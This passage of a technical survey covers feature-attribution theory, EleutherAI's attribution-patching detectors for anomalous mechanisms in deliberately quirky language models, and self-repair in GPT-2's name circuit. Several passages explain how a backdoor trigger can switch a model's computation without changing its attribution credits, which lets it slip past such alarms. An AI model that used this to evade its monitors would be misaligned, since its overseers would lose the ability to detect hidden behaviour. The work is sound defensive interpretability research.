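Two attribution methods can both satisfy completeness and still assign different credits. For *f* = x₁²x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, while the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each. Attribution methods often disagree in practice too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

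With a single feature, completeness determines the credit entirely. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

| Function | Credit, *f*(1) − *f*(0) | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 1 |
| *x*² | 1 | 2 |
| min(1, 2*x*) | 1 | 0 |

The credit is the same for all three functions because it depends only on the two endpoints, but the functions behave differently near the input. A small increase in *x* raises the first, raises the second twice as fast, and has no effect on the third.

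### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) generalised this problem in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Suppose a user wants to tell from the credits alone whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The increase would raise *x*² but not min(1, 2*x*). Since the credit is 1 in both cases, any rule must answer "yes" with the same probability *p* for both functions. It is therefore right about the first with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the credit and guessed.

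The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that the credits for a sum of functions are the sums of the credits for each function, so the example can be part of a much larger model. If the model is *g* + *h*, and *h* depends only on *x*, replacing *h* = *x*² with *h* = min(1, 2*x*) changes none of the credits.

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include such replacements, as neural networks are. The question must concern the model's behaviour near the input, so that knowing the output at the baseline doesn't settle it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no way of interpreting the credits is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. They apply this to practical questions such as whether a classifier relies on a watermark. Zero credit can't rule out that reliance, since *x* −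 *x*² gets zero credit but has a slope of −1 at the input, and a large credit can't establish it, since min(1, 2*x*) gets a credit of 1 but small changes to the input don't affect its output.

Some approaches escape the theorem:

- Plain gradients aren't complete, and they give the correct slopes of 1, 2 and 0. They are reliable only for very small changes.
- A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its endpoints determine its behaviour near the input.
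- A user can run the model again on altered inputs. At *x* = 1.1, the three functions give 1.1, 1.21 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of brute force can outperform both SHAP and integrated gradients.

The theorem also concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, whereas an alarm monitors one model and compares its credits across inputs. The theorem allows credits to change when that model is attacked, as they did for ML-LOO, but they can also stay the same. Suppose a model computes *x*² when a trigger *t* is 0 and min(1, 2*x*) when *t* is 1, and the baseline is *x* = 0, *t* = 0. At *x* = 1, the output is 1 with or without the trigger, and in both cases the Shapley value gives *x* a credit of 1 and the trigger a credit of 0. An alarm that compares Shapley values would miss the switch to a different computation, although running the model at *x* = 1.1 would reveal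 it.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows how little credits may reveal when a method satisfies both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the result, not quite accurately, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The survey itself argues that every attribution depends on choices such as the baseline, and that researchers should report these choices with the result. For an alarm, this means computing credits the same way for trusted and new inputs, and checking whether the alarm still goes off with a different baseline.

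Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim in their preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, that a ranking of features can't meet three reasonable requirements at once if the features are collinear, meaning that they vary together so closely that one nearly determines the other. The requirements are that the ranking be faithful, stable and complete. Ranking a collinear pair then amounts to a coin flip. They checked their theorems with a proof assistant, which makes errors in the derivations unlikely but doesn't establish that their definitions are the right ones.

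Their remedy is to average SHAP values over an ensemble of models. This may help show which features matter for a task in general. It is less helpful for finding a backdoor in one particular model, because averaging that model's SHAP values with those of other models could hide the backdoor.

Madsen and colleagues propose changing the model instead. They argue that attribution after training often measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of an intervention that a person would care about. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained on text with some words masked, so masking a word to measure its credit gives the model a familiar kind of input. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This approach does not help someone who receives a finished model trained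 in the ordinary way.

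## Attribution patching on quirky language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether attributing a language model's output to its attention heads can help detect when the model is following a faulty rule. The group described the work in two blog updates before Johnston and colleagues published it as a paper in April 2025. They believe they were the first to detect anomalies with attribution patching, which uses gradients to quickly estimate a component's effect on the output. Their attribution-based detectors did about as well as activation-based ones on one language model and slightly worse on another.

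There was some reason to expect more from attribution patching. A quirky model might compute both the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer for every question, then use the name in the prompt only to choose between them. Its activations would then be similar whichever answer it gave, but different components would determine the output. EleutherAI raised this possibility in its first update, and Mallen and colleagues had already found some support for it. They trained classifiers for true statements on normal prompts only, then applied them to prompts where the model followed the faulty rule. The best type still recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between classifiers for faulty answers and classifiers for correct ones. This suggests that the correct answer was largely present inside the model even when the model didn't give it.

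### The questions, the rules and the names

Mallen and colleagues built 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each set has its own faulty rule and measure of difficulty. These are six of them:

| Task | Question | Faulty rule | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one | The smaller of the two numbers is large |
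| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Check whether its country is one of the ten most populous | The city is small |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Check whether its longitude is above 0 | The city is small |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Look for any of 2,000 positive words | Other language models do badly on it |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for a negation word in the second sentence | Other language models do badly on it |
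| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Check whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage | Other language models do badly on it |

For example, 27 + 45 is 72, but the faulty rule gives 82, so a model that follows the rule accepts "27 + 45 = 82" and rejects "27 + 45 = 72". If the prompt proposes 73, the model should answer "false" under either rule, so a detector that flags this case has found an abnormal mechanism behind a correct output.

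For each task, Johnston and colleagues trained one copy each of two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 16 "Alice-like" names for correct answers and 16 "Bob-like" names for the faulty rule. The first update excluded two tasks, about capital cities and book authorship, because the models began to overfit before they learned the rule. The paper's detailed results cover the other ten, five of which are arithmetic.

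The models were trained on questions of every difficulty, but the detectors' trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter and used only four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve names of each kind, so a detector could no longer identify anomalies by their unfamiliar names, as it could in the original version.

Mallen and colleagues' detector did significantly worse with this change. EleutherAI had expected it to still work well, because the classifiers it relies on should not depend on the name.

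Because the test questions were hard, normal test prompts in two tasks unintentionally differed from the trusted prompts in their answers as well as their difficulty. In the population task, the easy questions are about large cities and the hard ones about small cities, so the correct answer was "yes" for all the easy questions and "no" for all the hard ones. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

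### Estimating the effect of one attention head

Ablating every head separately takes one run per head, and both models have 1,024 heads. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once from the gradient:

effect of ablating the head ≈ (ā − a) · ∂L/∂a.

Here, a is the head's activity on the current prompt, ā is the mean activity that replaces it, L is the logit difference (the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No"), and ∂L/∂a is the gradient of L with respect to a.

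Suppose a head's activity consists of two numbers, (2, 1), its mean is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Then

(1 − 2, 1 − 1) · (0.5, −0.2) = (−1)(0.5) + (0)(−0.2) = −0.5.

Replacing the head's activity with its mean should lower the logit difference by about 0.5, so the head was pushing the answer towards "Yes". The second number adds nothing to this estimate, even though its gradient is nonzero, because it is already at its mean.

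Now suppose the head has the same activity, (2, 1), on another prompt, but the gradient is (0.1, −0.2). The estimated effect is only −0.1 because the later layers use the head's output less. A detector that reads only this head's activations would find no difference between the two prompts. Attribution can therefore detect a change in how the model uses information even when the information stays the same.

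Nanda considers GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, on a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Patching every head at every position separately would take 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, which is 30,000 times less.

He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real interventions. In his experience, the approximation is decent for small pieces of activity, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. EleutherAI applied the method to heads, where it should work best, but fed the estimates directly into the detector. These estimates can be wrong, for instance where attention is saturated, as *AtP* (2024) explains. The team doesn't report a comparison with real ablations, so it is unclear how accurate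 the estimates were.

### From credits to an anomaly score

Each layer of these models has 32 heads, so a prompt produces a vector of 32 estimated effects per layer. At each layer, the detector measures how unusual the new prompt's vector is compared with those of the trusted prompts, then combines the layers' scores into one. An activation-based detector does the same with the 4,096 residual stream activations at each layer.

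Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted vectors as a single cloud around their average. Johnston and colleagues also used the local outlier factor, which compares a point only with its neighbours:

local outlier factor = average density around the point's neighbours ÷ density around the point.

Density here is roughly one divided by the typical distance to the nearest trusted points. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means that the point is more isolated than its neighbours. Suppose the trusted prompts form a tight cluster, with neighbours 0.1 apart, and a loose one, with neighbours 1 apart. A new prompt 0.5 from its nearest neighbours gets a score of about 5 if they are in the tight cluster and about 1 if they are in the loose one. The method can also flag a point halfway between two clusters, even if the point is close to the overall average and so has a small Mahalanobis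 distance.

Replacing Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor raised the attribution-based detector's average AUROC from 0.639 to 0.730 on Llama and from 0.827 to 0.850 on Mistral.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a variant called probe shift. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads one layer's activations, trained to predict the model's answer on trusted prompts. In the first update, probe shift was the difference between the estimated effect of an intervention earlier in the network on the model's final output and its estimated effect on the probe's output. Suppose that ablating a head on normal prompts lowers the final logit difference by 0.5 and the probe's output by 0.4, a gap of only 0.1. If the same ablation on a new prompt again lowered the final logit difference by 0.5 but raised the probe's output by 0.3, the gap would be 0.8, and the model would no longer be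 reaching its answer in the way the probe had learned to track.

The paper defines probe shift differently, as an estimate of how much interventions in earlier layers can reduce the probe's accuracy. With the local outlier factor, probe shift averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.737 on Llama, almost the same as the plain credits. Its main advantage in the first update was that its performance depended less on the choice of layer.

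### Results on Mistral and Llama

The following AUROCs are for online detection with the local outlier factor:

| Task | Mistral: attribution | Mistral: activations | Llama: attribution | Llama: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.900 | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
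| Squaring | 0.966 | not reported | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.479 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.659 | 0.488 |
| NLI | 0.957 | 0.513 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.410 | 0.572 |
| Mean | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.730 | 0.762 |

Attribution's small lead on Mistral comes from comparing different sets of tasks. Attribution's mean includes squaring, where it did well, but squaring has no activation score. On the nine tasks with both scores, attribution averages 0.837 and activations 0.846. The comparison also depends heavily on one task, NLI. Without it, attribution averages about 0.82 and activations about 0.89.

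On both models, the activation-based detector was nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic tasks. Attribution typically scored around 0.9 on them.

The detectors worked even when the faulty rule gave the correct answer. On Mistral, attribution scored 0.844 on questions where the rule's answer and the correct answer agree, and 0.840 where they differ. This doesn't establish that the credits revealed the faulty rule itself, because a quirky model also has to determine which group a name belongs to, and that alone could distinguish the prompts. EleutherAI suspected something similar in the population task. The estimated effects of ablating heads in the first layer clearly separated normal and anomalous prompts, perhaps because ablating those heads removes the information that the prompt contains a Bob-like name. Recognising a planted cue would still be useful for detecting backdoors, but an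 abnormal mechanism without a clear cue might not produce the same signal.

Attribution fell further behind activations in the offline setting. In the first update, the best detector based on probe shift averaged 0.864 on Mistral and the best one based on plain credits averaged 0.840, against 0.936 for activations. Access to the whole test batch helped activations most where they had scored poorly online. On sentiment, their score rose from 0.687 with online Mahalanobis distance to 0.975. Attribution still did better on NLI, scoring 0.960 against 0.814 for activations.

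The best online approach on Mistral also differs between publications. Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average online AUROC in the first update, 0.871, but averages 0.816 in the paper. Attribution with Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.805 to 0.827. Johnston and colleagues don't explain these changes, which are larger than most of the differences between the leading methods. Any ranking on Mistral based on a few hundredths of AUROC is therefore hard to justify.

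Llama provides a fairer test because EleutherAI kept it aside until the team had stopped trying new methods. The team had tried 19 combinations of features and online scoring rules on Mistral, and the best of many attempts tends to look better than it is. On Llama, every approach did worse on average. Even the offline detector that had reached 0.936 on Mistral dropped to 0.791.

### Whether attribution adds independent information

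A detector that is no better than another can still be useful if it catches different cases. Johnston and colleagues looked for signs of this by training detectors on each task at each layer and comparing their AUROCs. The AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor on activations, and 0.99 with those for a detector that used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. The correlation with the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60.

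For several other combinations of model, task and layer, activation-based detectors did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. The clearest case of attribution doing better is NLI on Mistral. Another is sentiment on Llama, where probe shift scored 0.741 and Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.541.

An exploratory experiment with adversarial images gave weak evidence for the same conclusion. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance in a classifier hardened against attacks. Attribution did slightly better than chance in the hardened classifier.

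The correlation of 0.60 is limited evidence that attribution and activations catch different prompts, because it compares AUROCs across tasks and layers rather than scores for individual prompts. It shows that the two methods tend to succeed on somewhat different tasks and layers. Two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.85 on a task could miss the same prompts, and combining them would then not improve detection on that task.

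EleutherAI tried two combinations. One merged the credits and the activations into a single vector before computing the Mahalanobis distance. The other computed a score for each and averaged the two. Here are the results from the first update for Mistral:

| Task | Activations alone | Attribution alone | Merged vector | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
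| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Mean over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

Neither combination beat activations alone. The merged vector mostly behaved like the activations and lost attribution's advantage on NLI, probably because a few dozen credits have little effect among thousands of activations. The averaged scores mostly behaved like attribution and also failed on sentiment. These experiments leave open whether a better-balanced combination would help.

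A detector that used attribution on NLI and activations on every other task would have raised the average to about 0.91, but one would need labelled anomalies to know that NLI was the exception.

### Why the detectors failed

Some of the models may not have been quirky enough to give a detector much to find. In its second update, EleutherAI measured how much higher a model's loss was on the other group's answers than on the appropriate group's. It did this separately for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts and took the smaller difference. A value below zero means the model doesn't behave as intended for at least one group. Llama's value was below zero on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, so no detector should be expected to succeed there.

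Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their published averages for Llama match the means over all ten tasks. Leaving out the three failures raises the average for attribution from 0.730 to 0.829 and for activations from 0.762 to 0.843. Much of Llama's poor average therefore comes from tasks on which the experiment didn't work, though attribution still scores lower than activations without them.

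Weak quirkiness can't explain all of the detection results. Llama learned to treat the two groups differently on population and sentiment, but detection was poor on both. Mistral hardly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors did well there. EleutherAI described Llama as less quirky than Mistral but still "unambiguously quirky", and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

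A better predictor was how far apart the two kinds of prompts lie in the model's activations. The team measured this separation at each layer as

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations on Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations over both groups. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. But S was only weakly related to how differently the model answered the two kinds of prompts, so a large change in behaviour can leave little trace in the average activations. Nor can an owner calculate S in advance, because that requires knowing which prompts are anomalous.

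Attribution should have an advantage in this situation, and on Llama it had one for sentiment but not for population. One possible reason is that the detectors' main features covered only attention heads. In a separate analysis, EleutherAI exchanged activity between matching Alice and Bob prompts and estimated the effect of each connection between components. On several tasks, a connection between the last two MLP layers, which process each word's information separately, appeared to have a large effect on switching between the two behaviours. Patching attention heads couldn't have found this connection. The evidence is tentative, since *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates of this kind matched real patching only weakly (R² = 0.27). The analysis also needs known anomalies, so it can't serve as a detector.

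On SciQ, the reversal of the correct answers between easy and hard questions probably caused much of the poor detection. In the first update, one probe-shift detector scored only 0.123 on the SciQ questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer differ. This is far worse than chance and means that the detector usually ranked the normal prompt as more anomalous. Since the trusted answers were almost all "true", the faulty rule's "true" looked more like the trusted data than the correct "false" did. Attribution may be especially vulnerable to this problem because it measures how much each head raises one answer relative to the other, so credits can change sign when the answer changes. Activation-based detectors had the problem too, and one scored 0.195 on the same questions.

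EleutherAI also hoped that representing activations better would help, so it tried sparse autoencoders and normalising flows, which transform the activations to follow a simpler distribution. On Llama, the best detectors of both types averaged 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

EleutherAI had already acknowledged, in a summary of the first round of work, that none of its attribution-based methods consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations. After the Llama results, the team lowered the priority of mechanistic anomaly detection and said it might return to the problem if it found a compelling and significantly new approach. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low. They caution that two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models improve, and that performance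 on real tasks could fall to chance.

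## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2: where component attribution goes wrong

EleutherAI's detectors used gradient estimates in place of real ablations. Real ablations can also give a false picture of how a network works. The best-studied example is a language model completing a sentence with a name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, does this. When they removed the three heads that seemed to supply the name, the model still predicted it almost as well as before.

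### How the model finds the name

GPT-2 should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues built test sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which in this example is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

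Wang and colleagues traced the mechanism backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a test sentence but replaced what the head sent directly to the output. The replacement came from a sentence with the same template and three unrelated names, so it kept the grammar but removed the information about which name occurs twice. This technique, path patching, leaves the other heads unchanged. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect. They then used path patching to find which earlier heads influenced those late heads, and so on towards the input.

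They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on the position of the first occurrence.
2. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more heads, the "negative name movers", lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the penalty when the model is wrong.

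If the model works by rejecting the repeated name, as this account says, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time.

### The heads that take over

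To check for missing heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their activity with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others had behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

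This ablation alone suggests that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching suggests that they are the main source of the answer, because it measures their direct contribution without letting other heads respond. Both measurements are correct. Path patching shows what the name movers contribute in an ordinary run, while ablation shows what the model would lose without them, so an attribution that reports only one leaves out part of the mechanism.

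Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that other layers also compensate for an ablated attention layer in language models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this self-repair, though it may encourage it.

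### Measuring self-repair

*Copy Suppression* (2023) calculated how much of the repair in GPT-2 small comes from each later component. If component *c* contributes *x*_c to the logit difference before the name movers are gone and *y*_c afterwards, its share is

(*y*_c − *x*_c) / Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the components downstream of the name movers. The two negative name movers account for 39%. They normally push down a name that earlier heads have promoted, and they push less when those heads are silent. A good part of the "repair" is therefore a brake being released, and only the rest can come from backup heads stepping in.

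Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, typically over a million tokens, by substituting the head's activity on unrelated text. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

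Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. Ablating the head removes the full 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

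Some of this compensation comes from simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its output, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. If this factor is *S* before the ablation and *S*′ after it, and no later component reacts, then

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE.

A useful head tends to push in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller and LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% rescaling hides almost two fifths of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

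They think circuit discovery can still work despite most of these errors. A few components matter far more than the rest, so underestimating an effect by a third rarely changes which heads are included in the circuit. An anomaly detector is probably more vulnerable because it compares the sizes of the credits across prompts. If self-repair makes the credits vary widely among normal prompts, an abnormal mechanism has to change them more to stand out.

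### Wrong credits, working alarms

A function of two inputs is enough to show how redundancy affects an alarm:

*y* = min(1, *a* + *b*).

Let *a* be the contribution of the name-mover heads and *b* that of the backup heads. On normal prompts *a* = *b* = 1, and ablating either group sets its contribution to 0. This is a simplification, since some backup heads change their behaviour only after the name movers are ablated.

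The output is 1. The gradient is zero for both inputs because their sum is far enough above the cap that a small change makes no difference. Ablating *a* or *b* alone also changes nothing. Both methods therefore give the inputs no credit, although ablating the two together reduces the output to 0. Integrated gradients does better, giving each input a credit of 0.5. As both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises for the first half of the path and stays flat for the second.

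Now suppose that a detector learns these normal credits and then receives two unusual prompts with the same output:

| Prompt | *a*, *b* | Output | Single-ablation credits | Integrated gradients | Cost of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Backup missing | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Main heads doubled | 2, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | ⅔, ⅓ | 1 |

When the backup is missing, the single-ablation credits change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and this change sets off the alarm. The alarm works even though a reader would wrongly conclude from the normal credits that neither input mattered.

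When *a* doubles, the single-ablation credits stay at (0, 0) and the alarm does not go off. Plain gradients also miss this change. Integrated gradients would detect it, as would an activation-based detector, which reads *a* and *b* directly. A larger *a* might not mean that the mechanism is different, but if it did, single ablations would not reveal it.

An attribution can also be accurate and still useless for detecting anomalies. Suppose the image classifier described at the beginning has a late "airplane" unit that responds to both wings and the attacker's checkerboard, and the label depends only on this unit. Attributing the label entirely to the unit correctly predicts the effect of switching it off. But the attribution is the same for an unaltered image of a jet and an image of a frog with a checkerboard, because it doesn't cover the earlier computation, where the two cases differ.

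Faithfulness and usefulness for detection are therefore separate properties. Credits that match the effects of interventions may not change when the mechanism does, and credits that yield a high AUROC may still describe the mechanism incorrectly.

### When the gradient misses a component

The zero gradient at *a* = *b* = 1 is an example of saturation, which also occurs in real attention heads. *AtP* identifies saturation as one of two common reasons why attribution patching gives little or no credit to components that matter.

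An attention head computes a score for each earlier word by matching a "query" from the current word against a "key" from the earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are only two words to score and one is 6 points ahead, its weight is 0.9975. Suppose patching its key puts it 6 points behind. Its weight falls to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.0025 at the starting point, so the gradient estimate of the change is −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03.

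The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what happens after them. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. In tests on Pythia-12B, with a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, it removed most of the serious misses among attention components. Many of the missed components were queries and keys. EleutherAI attributed effects to the heads' outputs instead, so saturation may have affected its estimates less.

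The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1.0, so the component no longer looks negligible. GradDrop requires a backward pass for every layer.

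Together, the two repairs turn attribution patching (AtP) into AtP\*, which is meant to produce a shortlist of components that researchers then check with real patching. This check easily catches false positives, but components missing from the shortlist go unchecked. To limit this risk, the method's developers patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

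These repairs suit a detector less well than circuit discovery. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem, but an online detector has to evaluate each prompt alone. GradDrop's absolute values also discard the sign of an effect, and a head that switches from supporting an answer to opposing it might be exactly what the detector needs to flag. An owner could calculate the upper bound using the trusted set, but it might not hold for a new kind of input.

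### A circuit's score depends on how one tests it

Wang and colleagues also tested the whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. The remaining heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated this test with small changes to the procedure:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
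|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activity from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary…") | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

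Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, which used individual connections at specific word positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before dividing, or divide for each sentence and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the first method gives a score of 100%. The second method gives 75% for one sentence and 200% for the other, for an average of 137.5%.

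The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. This matters for an online detector because it has to judge prompts one at a time.

There may be no correct choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a written program, so the algorithm is known exactly. One program reports what share of the characters so far are "x". It needs a connection that carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is ablated by setting it to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if its activity is replaced with that from another input, which leaves the information intact.

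Earlier researchers overlooked this when they evaluated three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods replaced activations with values from other inputs, but the reference circuit was based on replacing them with zeros, so all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work with connections, then evaluated all three against a reference circuit based on the same kind of replacement the methods used. All three recovered the circuit perfectly.

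A detector that replaces a component's activity with its average over the trusted set has a related problem. If the activity is the same on every trusted prompt and on the new one, replacing it changes nothing, so the component receives zero attribution even if the model has started to use it for a different purpose. Setting the activity to zero could reveal the change, but it would also push the network further from its usual range of activity.

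### Several circuits for one behaviour

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers and some duplicated heads. The simpler circuit matched the full model's logit difference more closely, even though it omitted heads known to play a part. It came within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46.

They therefore added a test of completeness. If a circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the model should affect both equally. The simpler circuit clearly failed this test. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The 26-head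 circuit must therefore also leave out something the model can use.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the field's criteria never singled out one explanation of a behaviour in their experiments. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could match the same network, and so could one algorithm applied to different parts of the network's activity. For example, "*a* alone" and "*b* alone" can both explain why the function min(1, *a* + *b*) outputs 1.

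Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of giving up on uniqueness and asking only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. An alarm can work without a unique explanation, provided that its procedure is consistent. If it searches for a new circuit on every prompt, it may find *a* on one prompt and *b* on the next even though the model did the same thing both times, and so raise a false alarm. Applying one fixed formula to every component avoids this problem.

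### Benchmark results and a test on learned features

Some methods do better than others despite this ambiguity. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common set of tests for such methods. Attribution methods and methods that learn by optimisation which components to switch off did best at finding circuits. Supervised methods did best at locating a specific concept within a model's activations. The features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to locate concepts, were no better than the raw dimensions of the activations.

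*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. To score circuits, the organisers kept the components that a method ranked highest, measured how much of the model's behaviour remained, and combined the results for circuits of different sizes into one score. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. The filtering might also help a detector, since unstable contributions are a likely source of false alarms, but it could remove the component where an anomaly would have appeared.

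Neither set of results shows which method would best detect anomalous computation, because the benchmark scores methods on their faithfulness to a model's normal behaviour. Researchers still have no agreed standard for evaluating claims about mechanisms, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework.

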